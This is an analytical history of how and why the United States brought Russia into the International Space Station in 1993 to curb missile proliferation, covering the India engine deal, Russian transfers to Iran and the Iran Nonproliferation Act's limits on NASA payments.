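# Bringing Russia into the International Space Station in 1993 to keep its rocket engineers from spreading missile technology

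## How Russia was brought into the space station, 1991–1993

The International Space Station is a permanently occupied laboratory in low Earth orbit, which the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European countries built and operate together. All of them except Russia agreed in September 1988 to build an American-led station, then called Space Station Freedom. They did not invite Russia to join until December 1993, two years after the Soviet Union broke up.

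The Clinton administration pushed to bring Russia into the space station for several reasons, one of which was to limit the spread of missile technology. Russia had inherited most of the Soviet rocket industry and could no longer pay for it, and American officials feared that its engineers, or the companies they worked for, would sell their knowledge to hostile governments. Officials hoped a shared station would help in two ways. According to the employment argument, paid civilian work keeps weapons engineers from selling their skills to other states. According to the export-conditions argument, a valued partnership gives a government and its firms a reason to obey export limits. Both arguments concern nonproliferation, the policy of stopping weapons, and the means and knowledge to make them, from spreading to more countries or groups. But they apply to different people, as two episodes in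 the early 1990s show. A group of engineers tried to fly to North Korea, and a state company contracted to sell rocket technology to India.

### An industry without orders

The Soviet Union never separated civil from military rocketry. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1995), a survey for the US Congress, reports that both shared a single budget and largely the same design bureaus, factories and staff. Funding collapsed after 1991. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001), an assessment commissioned by NASA, collected the views of ten specialists on Russia and security without attributing them. One recalled that state orders fell steeply up to the mid-1990s and that a "desperate search for foreign partners" led to deals with Iraq, Iran and India.

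Missile knowledge could leave Russia in several ways. Engineers could emigrate or work abroad for a few weeks as consultants. Companies could also sell the knowledge openly, through export contracts that bundled hardware with production equipment and training. Better wages at home might keep engineers from taking jobs abroad, but they would do much less to prevent export contracts, because the seller was the employer.

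North Korea tried to hire a whole team of Russian missile engineers. The fullest account is the *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments*, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) in California compiled from press and wire reports. North Korean representatives approached Anatoliy Rubtsov, a Russian solid-state physicist, at a seminar in Beijing in April 1991, and according to CNS the North Korean embassy in Moscow paid him to find recruits. In February 1992 he began looking in Miass, a town in the Urals and home of the Makeyev Design Bureau, which was responsible for submarine-launched missiles and the shorter-range Scud. He offered $1,500 to $4,000 a month. Ten of the recruits travelled to North Korea in August to check that the offer was genuine. On 15 October Russian police stopped 32 engineers, most of them from Makeyev, at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport,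 and on 5 November they stopped a second group, bringing the total to 64. The authorities held the October group at a rest house near Moscow for two months before letting them return to Miass. An expert from a Russian defence firm blamed the affair on low wages.

That diagnosis matches the argument for employing Russia's rocket engineers, though police and diplomats handled this case. Georgy Kunadze, a deputy foreign minister, threatened to suspend diplomatic relations, and according to CNS, North Korea promised in January 1993 not to employ Russian missile and nuclear specialists. These measures seem not to have been enough. *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles*, a 2017 Washington Post article reprinted by IOL, reports that American, Russian and South Korean intelligence officials later concluded that some of the Makeyev scientists reached North Korea and offered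 blueprints and advice. The article wrongly dates the airport arrests to the summer of 1993, so its other details need some caution.

It is hard to say how large the wider danger was. One of the specialists in Logsdon and Millar thought that Russian officials and scientists had orchestrated much of the fear of a brain drain to get Western dollars. American officials still took the danger seriously, even before Clinton took office. Western governments set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow in the early 1990s to fund civilian research by former weapons scientists, and the administration of George H. W. Bush began to consider cooperation in space. According to Logsdon and Millar, the administration mainly wanted to find non-military work for Russian scientists and engineers and to give American companies access to Russian space technology.

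In June 1992 Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, agreed that the US Space Shuttle would dock with Mir, the space station that Russia had inherited from the Soviet Union. NASA also gave a study contract to Energia, the lead Russian company in human spaceflight. NASA now had a civilian counterpart, the Russian Space Agency, which Yeltsin had created early that year under Yuri Koptev, a former deputy director of the ministry that oversaw the missile industry. In October the two agencies signed an agreement on the Shuttle–Mir programme. These were modest steps, and a dispute over India stood in the way of larger ones.

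### The missile export rules and the India contract

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal agreement among supplier states to restrict exports of missiles, rockets and the technology to make them. The restrictions cover technology for any rocket that can carry a 500-kilogram payload 300 kilometres or more. A rocket that can put a communications satellite into orbit easily exceeds this threshold, so the rules cover space launchers as well as missiles, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. Richard Boucher, a State Department spokesman, defended this by saying that the technology was virtually identical for either purpose, so governments had to "draw the line on the basis of technology involved", as Scherr (1992) reported in *Missile Technology Sale Draws US Sanctions*.

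The sale that Boucher was talking about went back to Soviet times. Glavkosmos, the trading company of the Soviet space industry, had agreed to supply the Indian Space Research Organisation with two cryogenic rocket stages and the technology to build more. A cryogenic engine burns propellants kept liquid at very low temperature, in this case liquid hydrogen, and is an efficient way to lift heavy satellites. Iran Watch's *Glavkosmos* (2004) dates the agreement to January 1991. (Logsdon and Millar put it in 1992, which is the year in which the United States acted against it.)

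Officials estimated the contract at $350 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993) quotes an American official's guess that the engines might fetch only $2 million or $3 million each without the accompanying technology. If that guess was right, two engines made up less than 2 per cent of the price, and the rest paid for the know-how India needed to make its own.

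On 11 May 1992 the Bush administration imposed sanctions on both organisations. For two years neither could receive American exports that required a licence, sell anything to the United States or win US government contracts. American law required such penalties when one country outside the MTCR sold controlled technology to another, and neither Russia nor India was a member. The State Department offered to consider a waiver if the parties gave up the deal.

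Both governments replied that the technology was of no use for missiles, and they had a good case about the engines themselves. A group of 60 scientists, many of them American, supported them, pointing out that liquid hydrogen cannot be stored in a waiting rocket. Crews have to load it at extremely low temperature before launch, which makes it a poor fuel for a weapon that must be ready at short notice. No country had ever powered a ballistic missile with it. India Environment Portal's *Russia`s selfish volte face* (1993), which reports the scientists' statement, also quotes a Moscow newspaper's view that the American aerospace lobby simply wanted to protect jobs. The American position rested on the regime's rule about classes of technology, and on the worry that training and production equipment would make India better at rocketry in general, even if this particular engine never went into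 a missile. India was a nuclear-capable state in a dangerous confrontation with Pakistan, and American officials were reluctant to trust its assurances.

### The bargain of 1993

When Clinton took office in January 1993, several of his advisers, including his budget director, Leon Panetta, wanted to cancel the American station, Space Station Freedom. In March Clinton instead ordered NASA to redesign it at lower cost. Seeing an opportunity, Koptev and the head of Energia, Yuri Semenov, wrote to NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, on 16 March. They said the two countries could save "billions of dollars" by merging their plans, since Russia meant to replace Mir with a new station.

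Meanwhile, the White House was looking for something dramatic to offer Yeltsin, who was fighting a parliament that wanted to remove him. Clinton brought a $1.6 billion aid package to the Vancouver summit of 3–4 April, where the two presidents set up a joint commission on energy and space under Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin. The two governments worked out their later space agreements through this Gore–Chernomyrdin Commission. The presidents also discussed India, and according to press reports that Logsdon and Millar cite, Yeltsin hinted that he might cancel the Indian contract if the United States made up the lost revenue. The Americans replied that a part in the space station and permission to launch Western satellites commercially were incentive enough.

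That permission mattered to Russia because most communications satellites were American or contained American parts, and Russian rockets could not launch those satellites without a US export licence.

In June the House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 to keep funding the station. That month Chernomyrdin postponed his first visit to Washington after the Clinton administration made clear that nothing could proceed while the India contract stood. American officials threatened sanctions on a wider range of Russian organisations, which would have shut Russia out of the commercial launch market, but delayed them until 15 July so that Clinton and Yeltsin could talk at that month's summit of the leading industrial economies.

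On 15 July the Russian negotiators gave way and agreed that Russia would abide by the MTCR and deliver the engines to India without the technology to make them. The next day, NASA and the Russian Space Agency signed an agreement to study further Shuttle flights to Mir and a larger Russian role in the station.

Politicians in Moscow attacked the settlement. Ruslan Khasbulatov, the chairman of parliament, told deputies that scrapping the contract would be a national disgrace, and a bloc of opposition parties accused the government of trading the country's interests for American support. Glavkosmos denied that Koptev had the authority to agree to it, and a spokesman said the company would keep fulfilling the contract until the government decided otherwise. Glavkosmos said it had already handed over about 80 per cent of the technology, to which an American diplomatic source replied that India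 could not complete the engines without the rest. Both statements, reported in the Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal*, leave some doubt about how much the settlement withheld. Iran Watch dates the end of technology transfer and training to October 1993, three months after the negotiators reached the settlement.

Koptev defended the decision at a parliamentary hearing by arguing that good relations with the United States would bring in about $600 million, while the Indian contract would bring in only $350 million. He added that cancelling the Indian contract would remove a possible competitor in the launch business, which weakened the official case that security was the issue. His critics objected that the $350 million was under contract, while the United States had given Russia only a limited right to bid for launches. His estimate proved fair.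 The Office of Technology Assessment put NASA's purchases of Russian goods and services for fiscal years 1994 to 1997 at nearly $650 million. Russia also kept part of the Indian business. Under a revised contract of March 1994, India accepted two additional stages and two ground models in place of the technology.

With India out of the way, Chernomyrdin came to Washington. On 2 September he and Gore signed a memorandum in which Russia undertook to follow the MTCR's standards, an agreement on entry to the commercial launch market, and a plan for human spaceflight in three phases:

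- Phase One enlarged the Shuttle–Mir programme. The Shuttle would dock with Mir up to ten times, and American astronauts would spend a total of two years aboard.
- Phase Two would join a new Russian module to an American laboratory in orbit, as an interim station that crews would visit.
- Phase Three was the permanent station, with the European, Japanese and Canadian partners included.

The United States agreed to pay $400 million for Russian services in the first two phases. In a protocol that December, NASA and the Russian Space Agency scheduled $100 million for the 1994 fiscal year and $300 million more through 1997. The money bought real services, such as the use of Mir. It was also somewhat more than the full value of the India contract, so Yeltsin in effect got the compensation he had reportedly requested at Vancouver, in a form that Congress could accept.

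American officials had negotiated with Russia before consulting the existing partners, Europe, Japan and Canada. This caused some anger. At House hearings in October, supporters of the station argued over whether such an expensive and troubled programme should also serve as a tool of foreign policy. AIP's *New Role for Space Station* (1993) described the argument as a tug-of-war. Clinton won over the congressional leaders at a White House meeting on 29 November. The partners formally invited Russia on 6 December, and Chernomyrdin announced its acceptance on 16 December at the commission's second meeting, in Moscow.

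### What the administration wanted

Logsdon and Millar list five political motives for bringing Russia in:

1. to give Russian scientists and engineers civilian space work at home, when they might otherwise have worked on projects against American interests;
2. to give the Russian government and Russian companies an incentive to follow the MTCR and other nonproliferation measures;
3. to build ties between the American and Russian aerospace elites around Western values;
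4. to channel hard currency into the Russian economy and show support for Yeltsin and his reforms;
5. to help Russia keep its human spaceflight programme, one of the emblems of a great power.

The first item on the list is the employment argument, and the second is the export-conditions argument. The other three items have little to do with missiles, and the list leaves out the motives that concerned the station itself.

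One of those was money. Goldin told the House in October that a joint station might cost $3.5 billion less than the American design and be ready for permanent crews in 2001, two years sooner. By the following summer the claimed saving had fallen to $2 billion, and the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, did not accept even that. GAO's *Space Station* (1994) found that accommodating the Russians would require at least $1.4 billion in changes, plus another $400 million to cover Russian hardware that fell short of what NASA had expected. It concluded that there were no net savings to spend elsewhere in the programme.

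The other was the station's survival in Congress, and the partnership seems to have helped. A year after the station survived by one vote, the House approved it by a margin of more than a hundred. Logsdon and Millar credit the Russian partnership, but NASA had also redesigned the station in the meantime, which may have won some of the new votes.

The order of events is the best evidence of how much missiles counted among these reasons. The administration let the commission's first meeting slip by more than two months over the India contract, at a time when the House had nearly cancelled the American station. It then moved on space cooperation within a day of the settlement. According to the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1993), a senior official told reporters on 2 September that he would put the MTCR memorandum "at the head of the list" of what the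 two sides had signed. The press understood the agreements as a trade. Cockburn (1993), in *US and Russia link up in space*, wrote that Russia had promised to control its missile exports and cancel the Indian order in return for the station deal.

But the offer also had plenty of support for reasons other than missiles. Russian space leaders had proposed the merger to save money, and the planners of the Vancouver summit took it up as a symbol of alliance with Yeltsin. In the White House's *Joint Statement of the Space Station Partnership* (1993), the partners' invitation cites Russia's experience in space and broad cooperative relationships, with no mention of missiles. Clinton would probably have wanted Russia in the station even if no engineer had ever set out for North Korea. Concern about missiles shaped the offer's terms and timing and gave the administration something to demand in return.

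Officials tended to treat the two nonproliferation arguments as one. The Office of Technology Assessment combined them in a single sentence, saying that NASA's purchases preserve jobs and thereby both slow the brain drain and help keep Russia within the MTCR. But the arguments rest on different assumptions. The employment argument works only if the money reaches people who have missile skills and are tempted to sell them. The two Russian companies with the most at stake in the station were Energia and Khrunichev, the maker of the Proton rocket, and most of the engineers whom police stopped at Sheremetyevo worked for neither. The employment argument also doesn't require a partnership, since ordinary purchases can pay wages. GAO noted that the station design NASA produced in the summer of 1993, before Russia was a partner, already included hardware that NASA would buy from Russia.

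The export-conditions argument is about governments and company directors. It holds only if Russia values a benefit that the United States could believably threaten to take away, and if the Russian government can make its own firms obey. Glavkosmos's open defiance in July 1993 showed that this obedience was not guaranteed.

The condition and the wages can also work against each other. The condition has force only if the United States is willing to stop paying when Russia breaks it, but stopping would take away the wages meant to keep the engineers at home. The United States did not have to choose between them in 1993, because the India dispute reached its peak before NASA had paid Russia very much. Once the station depended on Russian modules and Russian engineers depended on American money, stopping the payments would harm both sides much more.

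## Whether station work kept missile engineers from selling their skills, 1994–2001

The employment argument depends on who received the money. The Office of Technology Assessment expected NASA's purchases of nearly $650 million over four years to preserve jobs in at least some of Russia's main space centres. In *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space*, it broke the sum down roughly as follows:

- $400 million for NASA's contract with the Russian Space Agency, mostly for Shuttle–Mir;
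- at least $210 million for a docking mechanism and the station's first module;
- $16 million for two satellite flights carrying biological experiments;
- at least $10 million for smaller purchases.

Khrunichev's share is the easiest to trace. The American company Lockheed was buying the first module from it for $190 million, and NASA's contract provided another $25 million towards the module, so Khrunichev stood to receive about a third of the total. The Russian Space Agency had only about 200 staff and relied on industry to do the work, so it must have passed most of its money on to companies, especially Energia. It is unclear how much of this money went to wages, or how many of the people who earned them had worked on missiles.

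The payments mattered to the agency. In 1994 it got about 450 billion roubles from the Russian treasury, half of what the government had budgeted, and the NASA contract added nearly 200 billion. But the industry was enormous, and some 200,000 people, about a third of the workforce, had left it in three years. Energia's hiring of young people had fallen from 2,000 a year to 200.

Some American critics disliked giving money to the industry that had built the Soviet missile force. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that most, if not all, of the money would go to the branches that supported spaceflight rather than missile production. That may have reassured the critics, but it weakened the argument that station work would keep missile engineers employed. The money could still have helped if companies had moved those engineers onto civilian projects, but the office offered no evidence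 that they had.

Russian space firms also had Western customers besides NASA. By the end of 1994, Lockheed's joint venture with Khrunichev and Energia reportedly had contracts and options for 15 commercial launches, worth more than $1 billion. One of the specialists in Logsdon and Millar thought such business supplied "the real flow of hard currency", and that the station mainly gave American companies the confidence to pursue it. If so, the 1993 bargain may have kept more engineers employed through launch licences than through the station.

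### The specialists' verdict

Logsdon and Millar made the main attempt to judge the results. Ten specialists wrote short papers for them, nine of the ten met for a one-day workshop on 18 December 2000, and the editors then chose excerpts to print. NASA gave the editors full independence, but some participants were judging their own policy. Leon Fuerth, Gore's national security adviser and an architect of the invitation to Russia, addressed the workshop, and one of the ten specialists had helped develop the space initiatives at the White House in 1993. Nobody collected data on engineers or their employers, and the editors acknowledged that no one had yet seriously tried to measure the effects directly.

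Most participants thought that cooperation had improved Russian behaviour. One said that hardly any of the known major station contractors had a public record of serious export violations or had come under American sanctions. The same participant said that an export control commission inside the Russian Space Agency had recently rejected a contract with Taiwan, and that most exporters among the agency's 104 facilities now had staff trained to vet sales. Another said that enterprises without Western work had often turned to sales that spread weapons technology, just to survive.

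Much of this evidence is about companies' exports, so it supports the export-conditions argument more than the employment argument. A company can refuse to sell to Iran while one of its engineers consults there privately. One participant conceded that even in the space sector "individuals continue to engage in questionable behavior", and another thought it very hard to tell whether employees were selling military expertise on the side.

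Some participants disagreed. One called space cooperation "hardly significant" as a measure against proliferation, because it could involve only a small part of the Russian rocket community and because the basic technology of ballistic missiles was fifty years old and available from many sources. The participant who thought that Russians had exaggerated the brain drain to get Western money also argued that neither NASA nor anyone else could stop specialists from going abroad. This participant thought the United States would do better to give Russian technology a market than to try to keep individual specialists at home.

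The good record of the station contractors does not show that station work caused it. NASA and the American companies chose partners that had something they wanted, such as a heavy launcher, a docking mechanism or long experience of keeping crews alive in orbit. These firms could find lawful Western customers without the station. An institute that specialised in graphite for missiles had fewer alternatives and more reason to deal with Iran. Firms with clean records may also have found it easier to win American contracts, and American officials had a motive to avoid sanctioning a company that was building part of their station. Nobody at the workshop had compared similar firms before and after some of them won station work, which would be a better test.

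A clean public record may also be incomplete. One participant described China's Shenzhou spacecraft as clearly an upgrade of the Russian Soyuz, and cited it as an example of how far transfers could go "without us noticing". Energia designed and built the Soyuz. The participant did not say who had helped China, and the example concerns a crewed spacecraft rather than a missile.

### Too many engineers for too few jobs

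James Oberg, a space engineer who had led the team that worked out the station's orbit in relation to Mir's, rejected the employment argument, though he had once had some sympathy for it. In a newsgroup post of September 1998, he called it "baloney" and then a fraud (Spencer and Oberg 1997, an archive of posts from 1997 to 1999). He wrote that most Russians who could build missiles had worked in factories that had no station contracts and had laid off tens of thousands of people years earlier. The companies with station money employed few missile specialists, and they too had laid off tens of thousands. Foreign missile programmes had never offered more than a few hundred jobs, he argued, so they could always find enough candidates however much the United States spent.

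In his lecture *The Russian Space Partnership*, Oberg (1999) cited the Moscow journalist Yevgeniya Albats, who had interviewed Russian rocket engineers on their way to Tehran for short consultancies with the Iranian missile programme. They were earning about $200 a month, roughly what space workers earned at home. Oberg inferred from the low pay that rocket engineers must be very easy to hire. North Korea had offered $1,500 to $4,000 a month in 1992, although it was asking people to move there.

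This evidence is second-hand and can be read in other ways. The engineers may have kept their Russian salaries while they were away, or their employers may have sent them. Low pay in Tehran would also have made it cheap to compete for them. NASA's planned purchases came to about $160 million a year, enough to pay some 67,000 people $200 a month if all of it had gone on wages. Not all of it did, because NASA was buying hardware and flights. The sum was still large enough to make a difference, but the problem was where the money went.

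Oberg doubted that much of the money reached ordinary workers. He estimated that Western space workers earned about twenty times as much as Russian ones. With wages this low, Russian companies could make very large profits on each commercial launch, because the launch agreement stopped them from undercutting Western prices by more than a few per cent. Yet important station hardware was underfunded, while managers at the cosmonaut training centre had houses worth half a million dollars.

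Some invented figures illustrate his main objection. Suppose that 50,000 missile engineers are idle and that station work employs 90 per cent of them, far more than it could have. That leaves 5,000 people for 300 foreign posts, or nearly 17 for each. The programme would have to employ more than 49,700 of the 50,000, or 99.4 per cent, before any post went unfilled. The 5,000 would also be enough to meet a larger foreign demand. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia*, a list of transfers that the press reported between 1990 and 1999, includes a claim that China was able to recruit as many as a thousand Russian weapons specialists in 1993. Even if all of them had been missile engineers, there would have been more than enough candidates.

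The objection is decisive if foreign buyers can use almost any engineer and almost any idle engineer is willing to go. It is much weaker if the buyers need rare specialists. Suppose only 40 of the 50,000 engineers can design the guidance system of a long-range missile, and a foreign programme needs ten of them. If civilian work employs 36, at least six of the ten posts stay empty, and the programme may fail however many other engineers it hires. The objection is also weaker if few engineers are willing to go. If only 1,000 of the 50,000 would ever work for such a government, and civilian work employs 900 of them, 100 are left to fill 300 posts.

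Rare skills may have mattered. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, an error of 10 kilometres is tolerable when a rocket puts a satellite into orbit but a serious problem when a missile has to hit a distant target. Long-range missiles also need advanced materials. A foreign government could therefore have plenty of rocket engineers and still lack expertise in guidance or materials. To exploit this, a jobs programme would have to find specialists in those fields, but NASA was looking for whatever the station needed.

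Oberg overstated his case when he said in 1999 that most of the engineers on the station knew "nothing about missile design and construction". According to a 1993 Wall Street Journal article that Logsdon and Millar quote, Energia and Khrunichev both built missile parts as well. Khrunichev had also set up a joint venture with a German company to sell launches on the Rockot, a converted SS-19 intercontinental missile. Station money therefore helped support companies that employed some people a foreign missile programme would have wanted. It may not have paid those particular people, since a company can build space modules in one department and missile parts in another.

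### Russian help to Iran

While NASA was paying for Shuttle–Mir, other Russian organisations were helping Iran to build missiles. The entries in the Wisconsin Project's list come from press reports, so some may be wrong, but together they describe help with most parts of a missile programme:

- In the mid-1990s Iran received technology for the SS-4, a Soviet medium-range missile, including instructions for making it.
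- In 1996 the Central Aerohydrodynamic Institute, known as TsAGI, and the state arms exporter contracted to build a wind tunnel and model missiles for an Iranian missile manufacturer.
- In 1996 and 1997 Inor, a scientific and production centre, agreed to supply special steel, foil and other missile materials.
- In 1997 the Polyus institute, the engine maker Kuznetsov, TsAGI and a Moscow technical university helped with guidance and propulsion for Iran's Shahab-3 and Shahab-4 missiles.
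- In 1998 Baltic State Technical University in St Petersburg set up a missile training centre in Iran with the Iranian defence industry, and Russia's own Federal Security Service recruited experts to teach there.

The United States imposed sanctions on seven organisations in 1998: Baltic State, Polyus, Inor, a graphite research institute, two companies called Europalace 2000 and MOSO, and Glavkosmos, the company behind the India engine contract. Neither Energia nor Khrunichev was among them. The Office of Technology Assessment noted in 1995 that Glavkosmos did not seem to be involved in any major joint space venture, and it did not name any of the other six as recipients of NASA money. Some of them could still have had small subcontracts, which would be hard to trace.

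Iran got help with guidance and materials, the things that separate a missile from a space launcher, largely from organisations outside the station programme. This fits the claim that station contractors behaved better than other firms, but it also shows that station work could address little of the problem. Most of the reported help also came through contracts between institutions, and the people who carried them out did the missile work as part of their existing jobs.

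Parrish and Robinson (2000) noticed a similar change in the brain drain. The original fear was that specialists would emigrate, but increasingly they stayed in Russia and trained foreigners there. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at Baltic State on national security grounds. A lecturer who teaches Iranian students in St Petersburg already has a job, so the offer of a civilian one would not necessarily stop the teaching.

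The station partnership did not stop Russian help to Iran, though there might have been more help without it. Congress responded to the transfers with the Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000.

### Paying weapons scientists directly

The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow directly funded engineers whom NASA's money might not have reached. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set it up in 1992, and it began funding research in 1994. By March 2001 its funders had put a total of $283 million into its projects, less than half of what NASA had planned to spend in Russia over four years.

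The centre paid scientists directly into their bank accounts. According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), an audit of the Moscow centre and a sister centre in Kyiv, senior weapons scientists earned $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian earned about $4. A full month's work would have paid about twice what the engineers bound for Tehran reportedly earned. American reviewers recommended rejecting projects if fewer than half the participants were senior weapons scientists, a category that included missile specialists.

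But in 2000 the United States paid only about 6,500 senior scientists, or 9 to 22 per cent of the estimated 30,000 to 75,000 across the former Soviet Union. Three-quarters of them worked on the projects for four and a half months or less that year, some for only a few days. The auditors had no right to find out what they did with the rest of their time. The State Department also could not check whether participants had weapons experience, and relied on the participants' governments to certify it.

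Missile engineers posed an extra difficulty because their most obvious civilian work was close to their old work. The State Department turned down one proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once because the same technology could launch several warheads.

The US Department of Energy ran a separate grant programme that had more trouble reaching the right people. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) reviewed 207 of its 929 projects. Full payment records were available for 97, covering about 6,450 people. More than half had never claimed experience with weapons of mass destruction, and about 972 were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons. In its report on the audit, the environmental group Bellona (2008) noted that people without weapons experience received almost half the money. The department's claims about permanent jobs were also doubtful.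 It claimed 350 at one Russian institute, but officials there could account for only 160, mostly part-time. The sample was not random, so these proportions may not hold for the whole programme.

Grants did not always keep institutes away from Iran either. The Arms Control Association's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* reported that some institutes in the programme also supplied technology and expertise for the nuclear power plant Russia was building at Bushehr.

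The best evidence of scientists' own intentions is a survey of Russians with knowledge of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, reported by Ball and Gerber (2005) in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*. They judged Western aid programmes successful overall, but a fifth of the participants would still consider working in a "rogue" state. People who say they would consider such work may never take it, and some may have hidden their intentions. The survey did not cover missile engineers. If a fifth of them felt the same way, 1,000 of the 5,000 left over in the earlier illustration would consider going, which is still more than three for every post.

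Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few Russian weapons specialists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. Most of those who lost their jobs seem to have found other ways to make a living without the space station's help, which makes it harder to credit the station with keeping engineers from selling their skills.

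It also raises the question of whether preserving these jobs was wise. An engineer who stays in the industry keeps his missile skills and may pass them on, while one who becomes a trader gradually loses touch with the work. Officials at ten nuclear and biological institutes told GAO's auditors in the 2007 study that American grants helped them attract and keep younger scientists. One contributor to Logsdon and Millar, who strongly favoured the station partnership, admitted that it had helped a military-related part of the Russian economy survive, and called this a gamble worth taking. Oberg was less willing to take that gamble because he thought the hostile state most likely to benefit from the money was a future anti-Western Russia.

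## How American leverage over Russian missile exports weakened, 2000–2026

The 1993 agreements gave Russia a reason to follow the MTCR, which it formally joined in 1995. Russian organisations helped Iran build missiles anyway, and Congress passed a bill requiring sanctions over missile transfers to Iran. Clinton vetoed it in June 1998, objecting that it demanded too little evidence and left him no discretion. He then sanctioned seven Russian organisations himself, which prevented an attempt to override the veto. Iran first flew its medium-range Shahab-3 missile that summer, and in January 1999 the administration sanctioned three more Russian institutions.

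Congress was not satisfied, and wrote a condition on station payments into the Iran Nonproliferation Act. Both houses passed the act unanimously, and Clinton signed it on 14 March 2000. *The Iran Nonproliferation Act and the International Space Station* (Squassoni and Smith, 2005), a Congressional Research Service briefing, describes how the law came about and how it worked.

### The ban on station payments

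Section 6 of the act dealt with the station. James Sensenbrenner, who chaired the House Science Committee, said Congress needed the section because of published reports that organisations under the Russian Space Agency were violating the MTCR. Those organisations may not have included the main station contractors.

The section barred the US government from making "extraordinary payments" to the Russian Space Agency, to organisations under its control or to any other part of the Russian government. The term covered payments for station work that Russia had promised to do at its own expense. It also covered any other payment for the station or human spaceflight unless a contract in force on 1 January 1999 required it, so NASA could not place new orders.

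The president could lift the ban by determining that:

1. Russia's policy was to oppose the spread of weapons of mass destruction and missile systems to Iran;
2. Russia was showing a sustained commitment to finding and preventing such transfers;
3. neither the Russian Space Agency nor any organisation reporting to it had made such a transfer for at least a year.

The president had to give Congress five days' notice and a written justification. The act also allowed payments to prevent an imminent loss of life aboard the station, payments for Zvezda (the Russian module where the crew would live), and $14 million for docking hardware. The first two exceptions covered essentials for the station, so even in 2000 Congress was threatening to block only purchases that NASA could forgo.

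NASA paid Russia about $800 million for station-related work between 1994 and 1998. Neither Clinton nor George W. Bush ever made the determination, so the ban stayed in force. Clinton used the exception for the docking hardware. NASA tried to stretch the safety exception to cover other Russian goods and services, but gave up after members of a House committee criticised its reading of "imminent" in October 2000.

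The ban put pressure on the Russian space agency, which could not meet the conditions on its own. The first two findings concerned the whole Russian government, so Koptev could have stopped every violation by the organisations under him and still not have received the money. The ministries he did not control had little to lose, because the space agency bore the loss of NASA's payments. Russia's contract to finish Iran's nuclear reactor at Bushehr was worth at least $800 million, about as much as NASA had paid in five years.

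### Whether the ban worked

Supporters argued that Section 6 had turned the Russian Space Agency into an advocate of export controls within the Russian government. According to the State Department, Koptev introduced significant security controls at many of the agency's organisations. Russia also extended its export laws to cover know-how transferred without hardware, set up an export control commission in January 2001 and gave its export control department enforcement powers in 2002. But the State Department official who listed these legal reforms in 2003 attributed them to cooperation with the United States in general, not directly to the act.

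The CIA reported that in the second half of 2003 Russian organisations were still supplying missile goods and know-how to Iran, India and China, and that "lax enforcement remains a serious concern". But Iran made slower progress with the Shahab-3 than American analysts had predicted in 1998, and had not fielded it in large numbers by 2005. The ban may have contributed to the delay, but the analysts may also have overestimated Iran.

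Members of Congress drew opposite conclusions. In May 2005 the House called the act a critical tool that "should not be weakened" for the sake of "lesser policy priorities", which some people took to mean the station (Smith and Squassoni, 2005, *The International Space Station and the Iran Nonproliferation Act (INA)*). If the United States dropped the condition as soon as it became inconvenient, Russian officials would have little reason to take the next one seriously. A month later Representative Dana Rohrabacher, who had helped draft Section 6, told a hearing that the strategy "has not worked". He blamed both administrations for threatening Russia without offering it anything in return for ending its cooperation with Iran.

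Critics of the ban also pointed out that the space agency was only one part of the Russian state, and that the defence and atomic energy ministries had made transfers of their own. A blanket cut-off therefore took American business away from a law-abiding spacecraft builder because of what a missile institute or a reactor exporter had done. It could also make matters worse by pushing companies into the survival sales that one specialist had described at the 2000 workshop.

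These objections are strong, but they apply only to a blanket ban. The United States could have penalised individual organisations for their own exports, giving their directors a reason to refuse a sale. That would have put less pressure on the Russian government to police everyone else, which was the larger promise of 1993.

### NASA's need for Soyuz

In its first few years, the ban had little effect on NASA because the agency could reach the station without paying Russia. The Shuttle carried most crews, and a Russian Soyuz spacecraft, which holds three people, stayed docked as a lifeboat. A 1996 barter agreement required Russia to provide 11 Soyuz for joint crews at no charge.

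On 1 February 2003 the Shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home, and NASA grounded the fleet for 30 months. Soyuz became the only way to reach the station, and the partners cut its crew from three to two to save supplies. The Shuttle flew again in July 2005, but NASA suspended further launches the next day because of a problem during lift-off. According to Smith's *Space Stations* (2005), Congress had by then appropriated about $35 billion for the station.

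The last of the 11 free Soyuz craft launched in October 2005 and was due to return in April 2006. After that, Russia could sell the seats to anyone, and its officials had said repeatedly that NASA would have to pay. The Soyuz served as the station's lifeboat, and without seats on it, Americans could stay aboard only while a Shuttle was docked. Bush also planned to retire the Shuttle in 2010, and its replacement was not due until 2014. The United States had caused much of this problem itself, since the Bush administration had also cancelled an American lifeboat to save money.

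Officials and members of Congress had several ways around the ban. The president could have invoked the safety exception, or decided that the law did not cover Energia, the company that made Soyuz. NASA could have built Soyuz craft under licence in the United States or modified the Shuttle for longer stays. Squassoni and Smith thought many of these options unlikely because of politics, cost, safety or time.

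In July 2005 the administration asked Congress to remove the restriction on new purchases permanently. The Senate passed its version of the *Iran Nonproliferation Amendments Act of 2005* in September. In its findings, it quoted the CIA on continuing Russian missile sales and noted that no president had ever determined that Russia met the condition for payments. The final law, which Bush signed on 22 November, lifted the restriction only until 1 January 2012, and Russia had to deliver whatever NASA bought by that date. The law also required the president to report who received each payment and what it was for, and to assess whether it harmed nonproliferation.

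The administration stressed that its proposal kept a separate ban on station payments to anyone under American proliferation sanctions. A company could therefore still lose NASA's business through its own exports, which was close to the targeted approach that critics of the blanket ban might have preferred. But the threat was weakest against Energia, where the most money was at stake. Only Energia made the Soyuz, so sanctioning it would have stranded NASA's astronauts.

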